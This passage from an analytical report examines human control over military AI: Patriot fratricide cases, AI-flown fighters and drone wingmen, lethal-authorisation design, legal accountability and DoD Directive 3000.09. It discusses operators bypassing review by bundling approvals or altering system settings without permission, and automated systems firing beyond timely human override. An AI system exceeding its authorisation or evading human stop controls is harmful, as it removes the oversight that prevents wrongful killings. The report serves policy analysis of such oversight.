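After a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute. Seck does not state the ship's fire mode, so the case cannot be classed as an automatic or a human launch. It still shows that the power to stop an engagement is of little use until someone realises what is happening.

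Two cases from 2026 may have little to do with automated air defence. In March, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. According to later reports relayed in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter is suspected instead. In December, the US military began investigating whether friendly fire had brought down an F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026), which does not name a weapon.

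### Do people make fast systems worse?

The Defense Science Board wanted more human involvement in Patriot. But Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human involvement will make AI-enabled systems worse in high-intensity war. The title refers to a television comedy in which two workers cannot wrap chocolates as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them.

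Hill and Gerras accept, for the sake of argument, that people and machines have different strengths. They deny that combining them always gives better results. Large numbers of sensors and unmanned weapons will demand decisions faster than people can make them, so a queue will form. Each delay makes the information behind the next decision older. Officers under this pressure will look for ways to clear the queue, such as:

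- bundling many recommendations into one approval;
- accepting recommendations without the required checks;
- changing the system's settings without permission, for example to let it handle more decisions by itself.

Approval would then be only a formality. The workarounds can also cause new failures, because a small change in one part of a tightly connected system affects the other parts. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable.

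Their essay makes a prediction but does not test it in an experiment. Its main military evidence for excessive deference is the testimony about Lavender, whose users did not have to decide within seconds.

The Patriot case partly supports the essay. Putting the launchers on standby was a workaround, and it interacted with automatic mode in a way the tactical director did not expect. But the commanders introduced it because they wanted more control over the machine, not because they were overwhelmed by decisions. There were only eleven engagements during the invasion, which is far from a constant stream of decisions. Delay is harmful when the threat is real, but it can help when the machine is wrong. In the Tornado case, a slower crew would probably have saved two lives, because the system was about to receive better information.

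Hawley's position falls between the essay's and the board's. He supports a high level of automation against saturation attacks and warns that operators who trust the system too little can hold it back. But he thinks current automation needs people at critical points, even though people are bad at waiting for those points and then stepping in. Removing the operators would eliminate their delays but not the system's brittleness.

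The joint-error calculation from the laboratory experiments can show when each side is right, if it includes the different costs of the two errors. As before, *a* is the system's accuracy, and *d* and *f* are the chances that the crew stops a wrong shot or a correct one. Here *f* includes delaying a correct shot until it is too late. If a wrong shot does harm *W* and a missile that gets through does harm *M*, human review reduces the total harm when

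(1 − *a*)*dW* > *afM*.

Dividing both sides gives

*d* ÷ *f* > [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (*M* ÷ *W*).

Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are equally harmful, and that the system's intended shots are the 11 engagements of 2003, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Human review then does more good than harm if the crew is more than 4.5 times (9 ÷ 2) as likely to stop a wrong shot as to block a right one. A crew that stopped 60% of wrong shots could therefore block up to 13% of right ones. In a hypothetical saturation attack with 198 missiles and two friendly aircraft, the ratio would have to exceed 99, so the same crew could block only about 0.6% of right shots. If each missile could kill hundreds of people on a crowded base, the required ratio would be higher still.

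Hill and Gerras are therefore most persuasive about mass missile attacks with few friendly aircraft nearby, and least persuasive about airspace as crowded as Iraq's in 2003. A force could use semi-automatic mode there and switch to automatic when a mass attack begins. But switching modes is risky because everyone who gives orders has to know which mode each battery is in. The tactical director's order to ready the launchers would have been harmless if the battery had been in semi-automatic mode.

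## AI pilots and drone wingmen: delegated control inside a human-led mission

A Patriot crew mainly chooses between approving each shot and letting the system fire. An AI-flown combat aircraft makes many smaller decisions about speed, height and direction before anyone considers firing, so its designers can divide authority more finely. They could combine decision control with collaboration by giving the AI decision control over flying, while a person sets the task and its limits and must approve any use of weapons.

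The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to work alongside crewed fighters in roughly this way. Public accounts of the trials give good evidence that AI can fly such aircraft, but much less evidence of human–AI collaboration.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to test whether AI could handle close air combat and whether pilots would trust it to do so. In August 2020, software from eight teams competed in simulated dogfights. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The fights allowed only guns, and the software knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real sensor can guarantee. The result is therefore better evidence of skill at manoeuvring in a simulator than of skill at air combat.

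DARPA also wanted a measure of trust that did not depend on what pilots said. In 2021, researchers fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors that recorded the pilot's physiological responses and gaze. The pilot worked on a battle-management task while an AI appeared to fly the jet. A pilot who kept looking outside to check on the aircraft presumably trusted the AI less than one who concentrated on the task. This method measures how much pilots rely on the AI, but it cannot show whether that reliance is justified.

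The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that lets engineers change its control software between flights. According to Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI*, a Vietnamese news report, AI algorithms completed 12 test flights in December 2022, simulating combat at short and long range while staying within airspace boundaries. In 2023 the X-62A flew its first close-range dogfight against a crewed F-16. The report gives 21 flights in total for this phase, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 km/h. DARPA did not disclose who won, so there is no real-world score to compare with the 5–0 result.

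A test pilot sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI and take over. At a closing speed of 1,900 km/h, two aircraft flying straight at each other cover the 600 metres between them in about 1.1 seconds. Nobody could approve each turn in that time, so an AI can manoeuvre at close range only with decision control.

By May 2024, the Air Force was confident enough to put its civilian head, Frank Kendall, in an AI-controlled F-16. The F-16 pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

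More recent tests addressed the problem of perfect information by using real sensor data. In April 2026, an AI flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, using data from the X-62A's infrared sensor. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, such tests usually rely on simulated data because real sensor data is often ambiguous and incomplete. A safety pilot was again on board. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the intercepts as successful but does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unclear. The company made both the sensor and the AI. The AI's task was to reach a tactical intercept position, so the tests do not show how well it would do against a pilot trying to escape or shoot back.

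### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in late 2026

In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded its first production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to General Atomics, for the FQ-42 Vengeance, and Anduril, for the FQ-44 Fury (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). The prototypes are called the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44. The service wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

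The Air Force was buying the aircraft before it had chosen the software that would direct them in combat. In late September a general responsible for the programme said the Air Force was close to choosing a supplier, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. On 26 October, Hivemind, a candidate program from Shield AI, flew several CCAs in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The company did not disclose the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

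Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. These updates could fix faults quickly, but they could also change how a drone reacts, making it less predictable to its pilot unless the pilot learned what had changed.

Trials with crewed fighters first used a substitute aircraft, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 through a mock mission over Nevada, which General Atomics paid for (TWZ, *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*). In a later test, the pilot told the MQ-20 to manoeuvre tactically, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and simulate an attack on a threat (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026).

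CCAs flew beside crewed fighters in summer 2026, but the fighters did not control them until early October. An F-22 pilot then sent "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, which carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the autonomy software, Singsit (2026) noted in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

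The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, the American football player who calls the plays. General Atomics' president described a larger role for the drone in the second MQ-20 test, saying in SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* that it used its own sensors to make independent decisions while carrying out the F-22's commands. Neither account describes a pilot changing the plan because of something the drone found, or the drone proposing a different task. The trials therefore clearly show delegation, but the mutual adjustment that would make it collaboration is still mostly a plan.

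### Who decides to fire

On 10 July 2026, a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, launching an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) calls the missile a live munition and quotes the Air Force's chief of staff saying it "was tracking the target". But Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described an inert missile and a digital target. These accounts may be compatible, because a missile without an explosive warhead can still fly and follow target data. The test shows that the drone can launch a missile, but not that it can find and correctly identify a real enemy aircraft.

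In November, a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely.

The U.S. Air Force's account of the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides on any release. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

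The two statements are consistent if a person approves a particular shot and the drone then carries out the launch steps. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* describes the test this way. In that case, weapon release uses an approval design, even though the same aircraft flies under decision control.

However, how much control the pilot has depends on the parameters of the authorisation, which the Air Force has not published. A pilot could authorise one missile against one tracked aircraft for the next 15 seconds, or missiles against any hostile aircraft in a certain area for the next 20 minutes. A person gives permission in both cases, but in the second the drone chooses the target and the moment, so the person exercises only prior control. The Air Force's assurance appears to rule out the second case. A published limit on how many targets one authorisation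 can cover, and for how long, would settle whether it does.

### What a pilot hands over with a task

In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) describe the general idea as delegating tasks to autonomous agents while people keep overall control of the mission. In practice, the pilot's control depends on what the order contains. A complete order to a drone would cover five things:

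1. **The task.** A waypoint tells the drone where to go, while an order to patrol leaves it to choose the route. An order to engage a threat leaves it more freedom still.
2. **The limits.** These include the area, the time, the permitted targets and any height restrictions or no-fly zones.
3. **The reports.** The pilot needs to know when the drone finds something, runs low on fuel or can't carry out the order, but constant messages would be a distraction.
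4. **The return of control.** The drone has to know when to stop and ask, for example if a contact's identity changes or its route would take it over a city.
5. **The lost-link plan.** The drone needs instructions for when it can no longer ask.

Public descriptions of the F-22 trials cover the first item fairly well but hardly cover the rest. The X-62A's safety pilot could take over the controls, but an F-22 pilot flying beside a CCA can only send the drone another order and has to rely on its software to carry it out.

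### When the link fails

An enemy who jams the radio link can cut off the pilot's control of the drone, although the Air Force says the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The pilot then has control only through the instructions the drone received before the jamming.

A reconnaissance drone that loses contact typically flies to a preset point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and then goes home. That may be a poor plan in combat, where circling makes the drone an easy target and flying home could lead an enemy to the base or the crewed fighter. Continuing the patrol would be more useful, but the drone could enter airspace that had become unsafe or forbidden after its last order. The Air Force does not appear to have published its rules for CCAs that lose contact.

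A lost link is harder to handle when weapons are involved. If the link fails before the pilot approves a shot, the drone has to hold fire. But the link might fail two seconds after approval, and three seconds later the pilot might learn that the target is friendly. If the approval lasts 20 seconds, the drone may still fire, and the pilot cannot stop it. If the approval lasts four seconds, it will have expired by then, but the drone may lose many good shots because it can't reach a firing position in time. The drone could instead check for a working link immediately before release. That would preserve the pilot's ability to cancel, but it would also let an enemy prevent the shot by jamming the link.

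### One mission from order to weapon release

The following mission is invented, though several of its steps resemble parts of the trials. A drone on patrol detects an aircraft 80 kilometres away, closing at 500 metres per second. The drone must fire before the distance falls to 40 kilometres, which leaves 80 seconds.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | The commander sets the rules of engagement and the no-fly zones | Commander |
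| On patrol | The F-22 pilot orders the drone to patrol an area for 20 minutes | Pilot |
| On patrol | The drone chooses its route, speed and height | AI, unless the pilot intervenes |
| 0–5 s | The drone detects the aircraft and reports it | AI decides what to report |
| 5–35 s | The pilot checks the aircraft's identity, judges it hostile and orders an intercept | Pilot |
| 35–55 s | The drone manoeuvres into a firing position | AI, unless the pilot intervenes |
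| 55–65 s | The pilot approves one missile against that aircraft | Pilot |
| 65–70 s | The drone runs the firing sequence and releases the missile | AI, within the pilot's approval |

The approval design works here with ten seconds to spare. If jamming delayed the messages by a total of 15 seconds, the drone would miss its chance to fire. The margin would also disappear if the drone detected the aircraft at 70 kilometres instead of 80, because the time available would fall to 60 seconds. In a close dogfight, where a chance to shoot lasts a second or two, a human could not approve each shot in time. The Air Force's promise about human approval is therefore practical partly because air-to-air missiles have a long range.

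The pilot makes the most important judgment between 5 and 35 seconds. The pilot can catch a mistaken identification by the drone if the F-22's own radar or another aircraft can check it. If the pilot sees only the drone's symbol on a tablet, approval may be a formality, as it was for officers who saw only Lavender's results. No published account of the trials describes this check with a real, unidentified aircraft.

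### An AI that offers to take over

The division of work in that mission stays fixed even when the pilot's workload changes. A pilot may have spare attention on patrol and none while avoiding a missile. Adaptive autonomy shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight simulator for testing this approach, which researchers at the French company Thales built with partners at the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

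Each participant played the pilot of a Rafale fighter. The mission was to strike several ground targets, refuel in the air, avoid surface-to-air missiles and stay out of forbidden airspace, while making radio calls and using a drone's data to mark a map. Participants flew it twice in each of three conditions. In the reference condition they had no help. In the manual condition they could switch on a simple autopilot for height and heading. In the dynamic condition an AI recommended that it take over, and if the pilot accepted, it flew the aircraft towards the next objective.

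| Average result | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mission time (minutes) | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Reported workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Reported alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The dynamic condition had the best results on every measure. Alertness rose, even though people often lose attention when automation takes over. However, the flights lasted only about ten minutes, which is too short to test long periods of monitoring.

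Paul and colleagues call this a pilot study and don't report the number of participants, any measure of variation or a significance test. Most of the averages fit multiples of one-eighth, which suggests only eight flights per condition, perhaps four people flying each condition twice. If each flight had three targets, as the mission map suggests, there would have been 24 strikes in each condition. The manual condition's 12.5% would then be three misses and the dynamic condition's 8.3% would be two, a difference of one strike. If participants flew the conditions in the order the paper lists them, they would also all have had more practice at the same mission before the dynamic condition.

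The paper also describes chest, wrist and forehead sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing and brain activity. The designers eventually want the AI to use workload and fatigue to decide when to shift tasks, but the paper does not show that the sensor data triggered any of its recommendations. The study tested an AI that offered to take over and a pilot who could refuse. That offer is decision support about who should fly. After the pilot accepted, the AI flew under decision control.

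The simulator also has a mode in which the AI takes control by itself when preset conditions are met, but Paul and colleagues report no results for it. The argument for this mode is that an overloaded pilot may be too busy to answer an offer of help. But that pilot may also be too busy to notice that the AI has taken over, and could plan as if the aircraft will hold its course. Paul and colleagues suggest warnings before a transition, which help only if the pilot has time to take them in. They also recommend giving the AI quick physical tasks, such as following a path, while people choose goals and make decisions that trade one value against another. Under that division, the AI could automatically steer an overloaded pilot's aircraft away from the ground without gaining any control over its weapons.

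### Can one pilot supervise several aircraft?

The number of drones a pilot can manage depends on how often each one needs attention. Suppose that flying the F-22 takes up a share *w* of the pilot's time, and that each drone needs *s* seconds of attention every *T* seconds. The most drones the pilot can supervise is

*n* = (1 − *w*)*T* ÷ *s*.

If the F-22 takes 60% of the pilot's time and each drone needs 12 seconds every two minutes, the pilot can manage *n* = 0.4 × 120 ÷ 12 = 4 drones. These numbers are invented and describe an average, but combat tends to produce several demands at once.

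In the mission above, the drone's work takes 30 of the 80 seconds, leaving 50 for the pilot, who needs 40 to identify the target and approve the shot. If two drones report different aircraft at the same moment, the pilot finishes the second decision after 80 seconds, 30 seconds too late. So a pilot who can manage four drones on patrol can handle only one such attack at a time, and only by ignoring the F-22 for much of that time. The pilot could tell the second drone to turn away, which would gain time but might give up a good position.

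Giving one order to a whole group of drones would reduce the pilot's workload. The Hivemind flight in October is encouraging because drones that keep formation and coordinate their own tactics need fewer instructions. Combining orders is easy for movement but not for weapons. If one click approves four missiles against four aircraft, the pilot either judges all four targets before clicking or approves some without checking them.

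Another solution is to have a second crew member manage the drones. Analysts expect this in China's two-seat J-20S fighter, but the F-22, the first aircraft the US Air Force will pair with CCAs, has only one seat.

The public trials do not show how many drones one pilot can supervise. In the October test, one F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A. Several CCAs flew in formation later that month, but the accounts do not mention a fighter pilot supervising them. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, both CCA types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. The Air Force could try more demanding combinations there. To find the limit, it would need to give the same pilots one, two and four drones, have some contacts turn out to be friendly, and count how many friendly contacts the pilots approved for attack.

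## Who is accountable: rules and proposals for support and control

If an F-22 pilot approves a drone's missile shot and the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft, several people made the decisions behind the shot. The pilot gave the final consent, engineers wrote the software that labelled the aircraft as hostile, testers judged the software ready, and a commander set the limits of the mission. Any account of responsibility has to identify which of them answers for the mistake, and the answer changes if the system can fire without anyone's consent to the particular shot.

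| | Decision support | Decision control |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Determines what the reviewer sees, such as the ranking, the reasons and the age of the data | Determines what the system fires at and how a person can stop it |
| **Tester** | Measures the system's errors and how many of them reviewers catch | Measures how the system behaves in the places, and against the countermeasures, it will meet |
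| **Commander** | Decides on the attack, and sets the number of reviewers and their time | Decides when and where to switch the system on, and within what limits |
| **Operator** | Judges each recommendation | Watches for errors and stops the system |
| **State** | Answers for an unlawful attack | Answers for an unlawful attack |

The operator's part shrinks most between the two columns, while the developer's and the commander's parts grow. Individual responsibility raises harder questions than state responsibility. The last row is the same in both columns because international law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court could convict any individual.

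### Precautions in attack and command responsibility

The main treaty text on precautions in attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, though both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

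"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the time available affects what the law requires. A staff planning a strike on a fixed building can spend weeks checking the target, but a ship's crew may have only 40 seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Most of the crew's duty therefore falls earlier, when they choose the firing mode and the waters in which to use it.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent from induced time scarcity. Time is inherently scarce when a missile is on its way. In Gaza, according to Israeli officers, commanders induced the scarcity by pressing staff to keep pace with the machine. The three scholars conclude that the practice those officers described breached the duty of precaution. Induced scarcity is a weak excuse for skipping a check, because the people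 who would claim the check was not feasible are the ones who made it infeasible.

They go further and argue that an army which knows a tenth of the names a system produces are wrong accepts that it will almost certainly attack people it is not allowed to attack. They say this can make the state responsible and expose individuals to war-crimes charges. That inference is harder to defend, because mistakes can be expected in any large bombing campaign, even if analysts pick every target by hand, and the crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if officers knew the error rate and skipped checks they had time to make.

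The separate doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This fits decision support fairly well. If reviewers approve unlawful strikes because they have 20 seconds for each, the commander who set that pace can hardly claim ignorance.

The doctrine fits decision control badly because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander may still be directly liable, for example for switching on an automatic mode in a place where the system could not tell airliners from missiles. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the commander knew about the system, so test results and training records would be important evidence.

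Units have little official guidance on how to apply these rules and proposals. Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas for human judgment, all based on the same body of law, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional writing. The site offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

### The responsibility gap and the blamed operator

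Many critics of autonomous weapons believe that decision control creates a responsibility gap. Suppose a system kills civilians, but the developer could not have foreseen that particular error, the commander activated an approved weapon in good faith, and the operator had no time to stop it. Nobody can punish the machine either. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap is only apparent, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of such a system.

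Their reply shows that people made decisions, but that is not enough for a conviction. Each person in the chain may have taken a small and reasonable risk, and a court cannot add these risks together to find one person guilty. The gap therefore exists in criminal law, but it is less specific to machines than critics suggest. For example, the US investigation found that the crew who apparently fired the Patriot missile at the Tornado in 2003 had followed the rules.

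The opposite danger is that blame falls on the operator closest to the use of force. Amoroso and colleagues quote an observation that an operator who overrides an AI system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong". An operator who accepts a harmful recommendation, by contrast, can blame the AI.

A short calculation shows how this could distort review. Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Accepting a wrong recommendation brings the reviewer an amount of blame *A*, and rejecting a right one brings *R*. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would reject the recommendation if *pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which gives

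*p* > *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*).

If mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections bring equal blame, the reviewer rejects anything more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistaken rejection brings four times as much blame, the reviewer rejects only what is more than 80% likely to be wrong, and would therefore approve a strike with a 75% chance of hitting the wrong man. Commanders can change *A* and *R* without changing the software, for instance by not penalizing reviewers for well-reasoned rejections.

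Under a veto design, blame can reach someone who did even less. After the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director. Both worries arise when legal judgment covers only the moment of consent or veto. The operator may then be punished for choices that others made earlier, or be found innocent with no further inquiry.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

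The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A veto design therefore counts as autonomous, under the label "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. This roughly matches an approval design, although the weapon may still time its own shot and steer itself to the target.

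US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Today notes that the 2023 text, like the 2012 original, does not explain "appropriate levels". The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement; such a requirement would rule out the autonomous weapons it regulates. Breaking Defense's opinion piece *Synthesized Command & Control* says that the directive requires human involvement in any lethal engagement by AI, but this is true only if setting limits beforehand counts as involvement.

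The directive's vague wording is useful because no single time requirement would suit every target. Ten seconds of judgment may be appropriate for an incoming missile and negligent for a family home. But a commander cannot learn from the directive whether 72 seconds per recommendation is enough for a targeting staff.

Other clauses of the directive set more concrete requirements. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input. Displays must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and the services must certify that operators have had suitable training. The directive also counts human error and faulty human–machine interaction as causes of failure, so a service cannot disclaim responsibility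 for a crew's confusion.

Some autonomous weapons also need senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. One of the two under secretaries is different for the second decision. The table applies the rules to some examples.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
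| A crewed ship's defences in automatic mode, against a mass missile attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Similar defences protecting a deployed uncrewed vessel | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| A weapon that disables equipment by non-lethal, non-kinetic means | Autonomous | No |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone with an optional approval mode | Autonomous | Yes |

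The tank example depends on the directive's term "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The same test helps to show how much a fighter pilot could delegate to a drone wingman. The drone would remain semi-autonomous, and need no senior review, if the pilot permitted it to attack one particular flight of four enemy aircraft, but it would be autonomous if the pilot permitted it to attack any hostile aircraft in an area for 20 minutes.

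The defensive exceptions follow from how little time there is to respond. They waive only the senior review, so the testing and training requirements still apply. They cover attacks on equipment, which the directive calls materiel, but not attacks on people. However, a crewed aircraft is arguably materiel too, so this wording alone would not prevent another shootdown like those of 2003. The exception for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify by urgency, because the weapon would be protecting a machine rather than a crew.

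An exempt defensive weapon must also give its operators a real chance to stop it. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If a crew has one second to use a stop button, the system arguably fails that definition and loses the exception. The directive does not specify how many seconds would be enough, so the outcome may depend on who assesses the system.

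The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those approved. One supplier expects drone wingmen to receive software updates overnight. If an autonomous weapon received such updates, this rule would be hard to apply because someone would have to decide by morning whether the change was substantial.

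The directive binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, or law enforcement and border control.

### Does software that only recommends fall outside?

The 2023 directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", whatever their degree of autonomy. But it defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those whose software points out potential targets or ranks selected ones. The directive therefore covers a ranking program that is part of a weapon, but probably not the same program running on a computer at headquarters. Maven is hard to classify because it both recommends targets and passes the approved order to the unit that fires.

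Even if the directive covered Maven, the software would be at most semi-autonomous and would not need senior review. Coverage would determine whether the ordinary requirements apply, including realistic testing, certified training, and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. The data requirement is directly relevant to the Minab strike, in which the targeting database was years out of date.

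Software outside the directive is still subject to other rules. The law of war applies to the attack, and the Pentagon's AI principles require its staff to use judgment and care and to remain responsible for the systems they deploy. These principles are too general for a tester to work out from them how many of a system's errors reviewers should catch.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-driven kill chain itself as a weapon system. This would close the loophole, but a kill chain also contains maps, databases and messaging tools, and testing each of them as a weapon would make little sense. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. One modest update would extend the directive's requirements to any software that nominates or ranks targets, wherever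 it runs.

### The rewrite, Congress and the United Nations

The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. According to CSIS, the Pentagon must then review the directive every year, which gives it a fixed review schedule for the first time.

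Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. Annual review is sensible for a fast-changing technology, but 90 days is a short time to work out new testing standards.

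Readers of any new version should compare its exceptions, test requirements and definition of operator supervision with those of 2023. A change to any of these could widen the use of decision control even if the phrase about human judgment stayed the same.

Congress could set firmer limits, since the Pentagon cannot rewrite a statute alone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence authorisation bill that, as it stood in June 2026, would write a requirement for human judgment into law. Like the directive, the bill does not define that judgment. It would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress any incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing. These reporting duties may matter more than the human judgment requirement, because legislators could tell whether the Pentagon had met them.

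National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that section 917 of the Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational testing. The organisation that wanted to field a weapon would then help to judge whether it was ready. In early October 2026, only the Senate's version of the bill contained the provision. Defense Secretary Hegseth had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to prepare a similar command by October 2027.

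A group of government experts at the United Nations has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years. Hepworth and colleagues note that by 2025 the group had moved from the term "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase resembles the American one and is just as hard to apply. The group works by consensus, and its mandate ran to a treaty review conference in November 2026, so the 2025 wording was a negotiating text that bound no state. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, so decision support is left largely to national rules.

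### Supplier terms and the Anthropic dispute

An AI supplier can try to limit decision control through its contract. In February and March 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response "unprecedented coercive actions". It also describes an order for a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

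Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so "any lawful use" can include decision control. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out decision control for a weapon that depended on the company's models, even one that senior officials had approved.

A limit set by a supplier is fragile, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, and it was already phasing Anthropic's model out of Maven. The supplier may also not be able to see how a classified system uses its product. Another objection, one of principle, is that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how a country fights. This objection would be stronger if the law stated the limits clearly, because companies would then have less reason to write their own.

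### Testing an approval design and a veto design

Boardman and Butcher, two British defence researchers, set out conditions for meaningful human control in a 2019 paper for NATO. The person needs freedom to choose, the ability to influence the system, and time to do so. They must also understand the situation well enough and be able to predict what the system will do. These conditions don't specify when in the process the person consents, so they can apply to both approval and veto designs.

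The table tests the approval step for Lavender's names, as Israeli officers described it, and the Goalkeeper naval gun in its autonomous mode.

| Condition | Lavender's approval step | Goalkeeper's veto, used on open water |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | Weak: officers felt they had to treat the output as an order | Good: the crew can leave the mode off |
| Ability to influence | Present: an officer can reject a name | Present, mostly through choosing when to use the mode |
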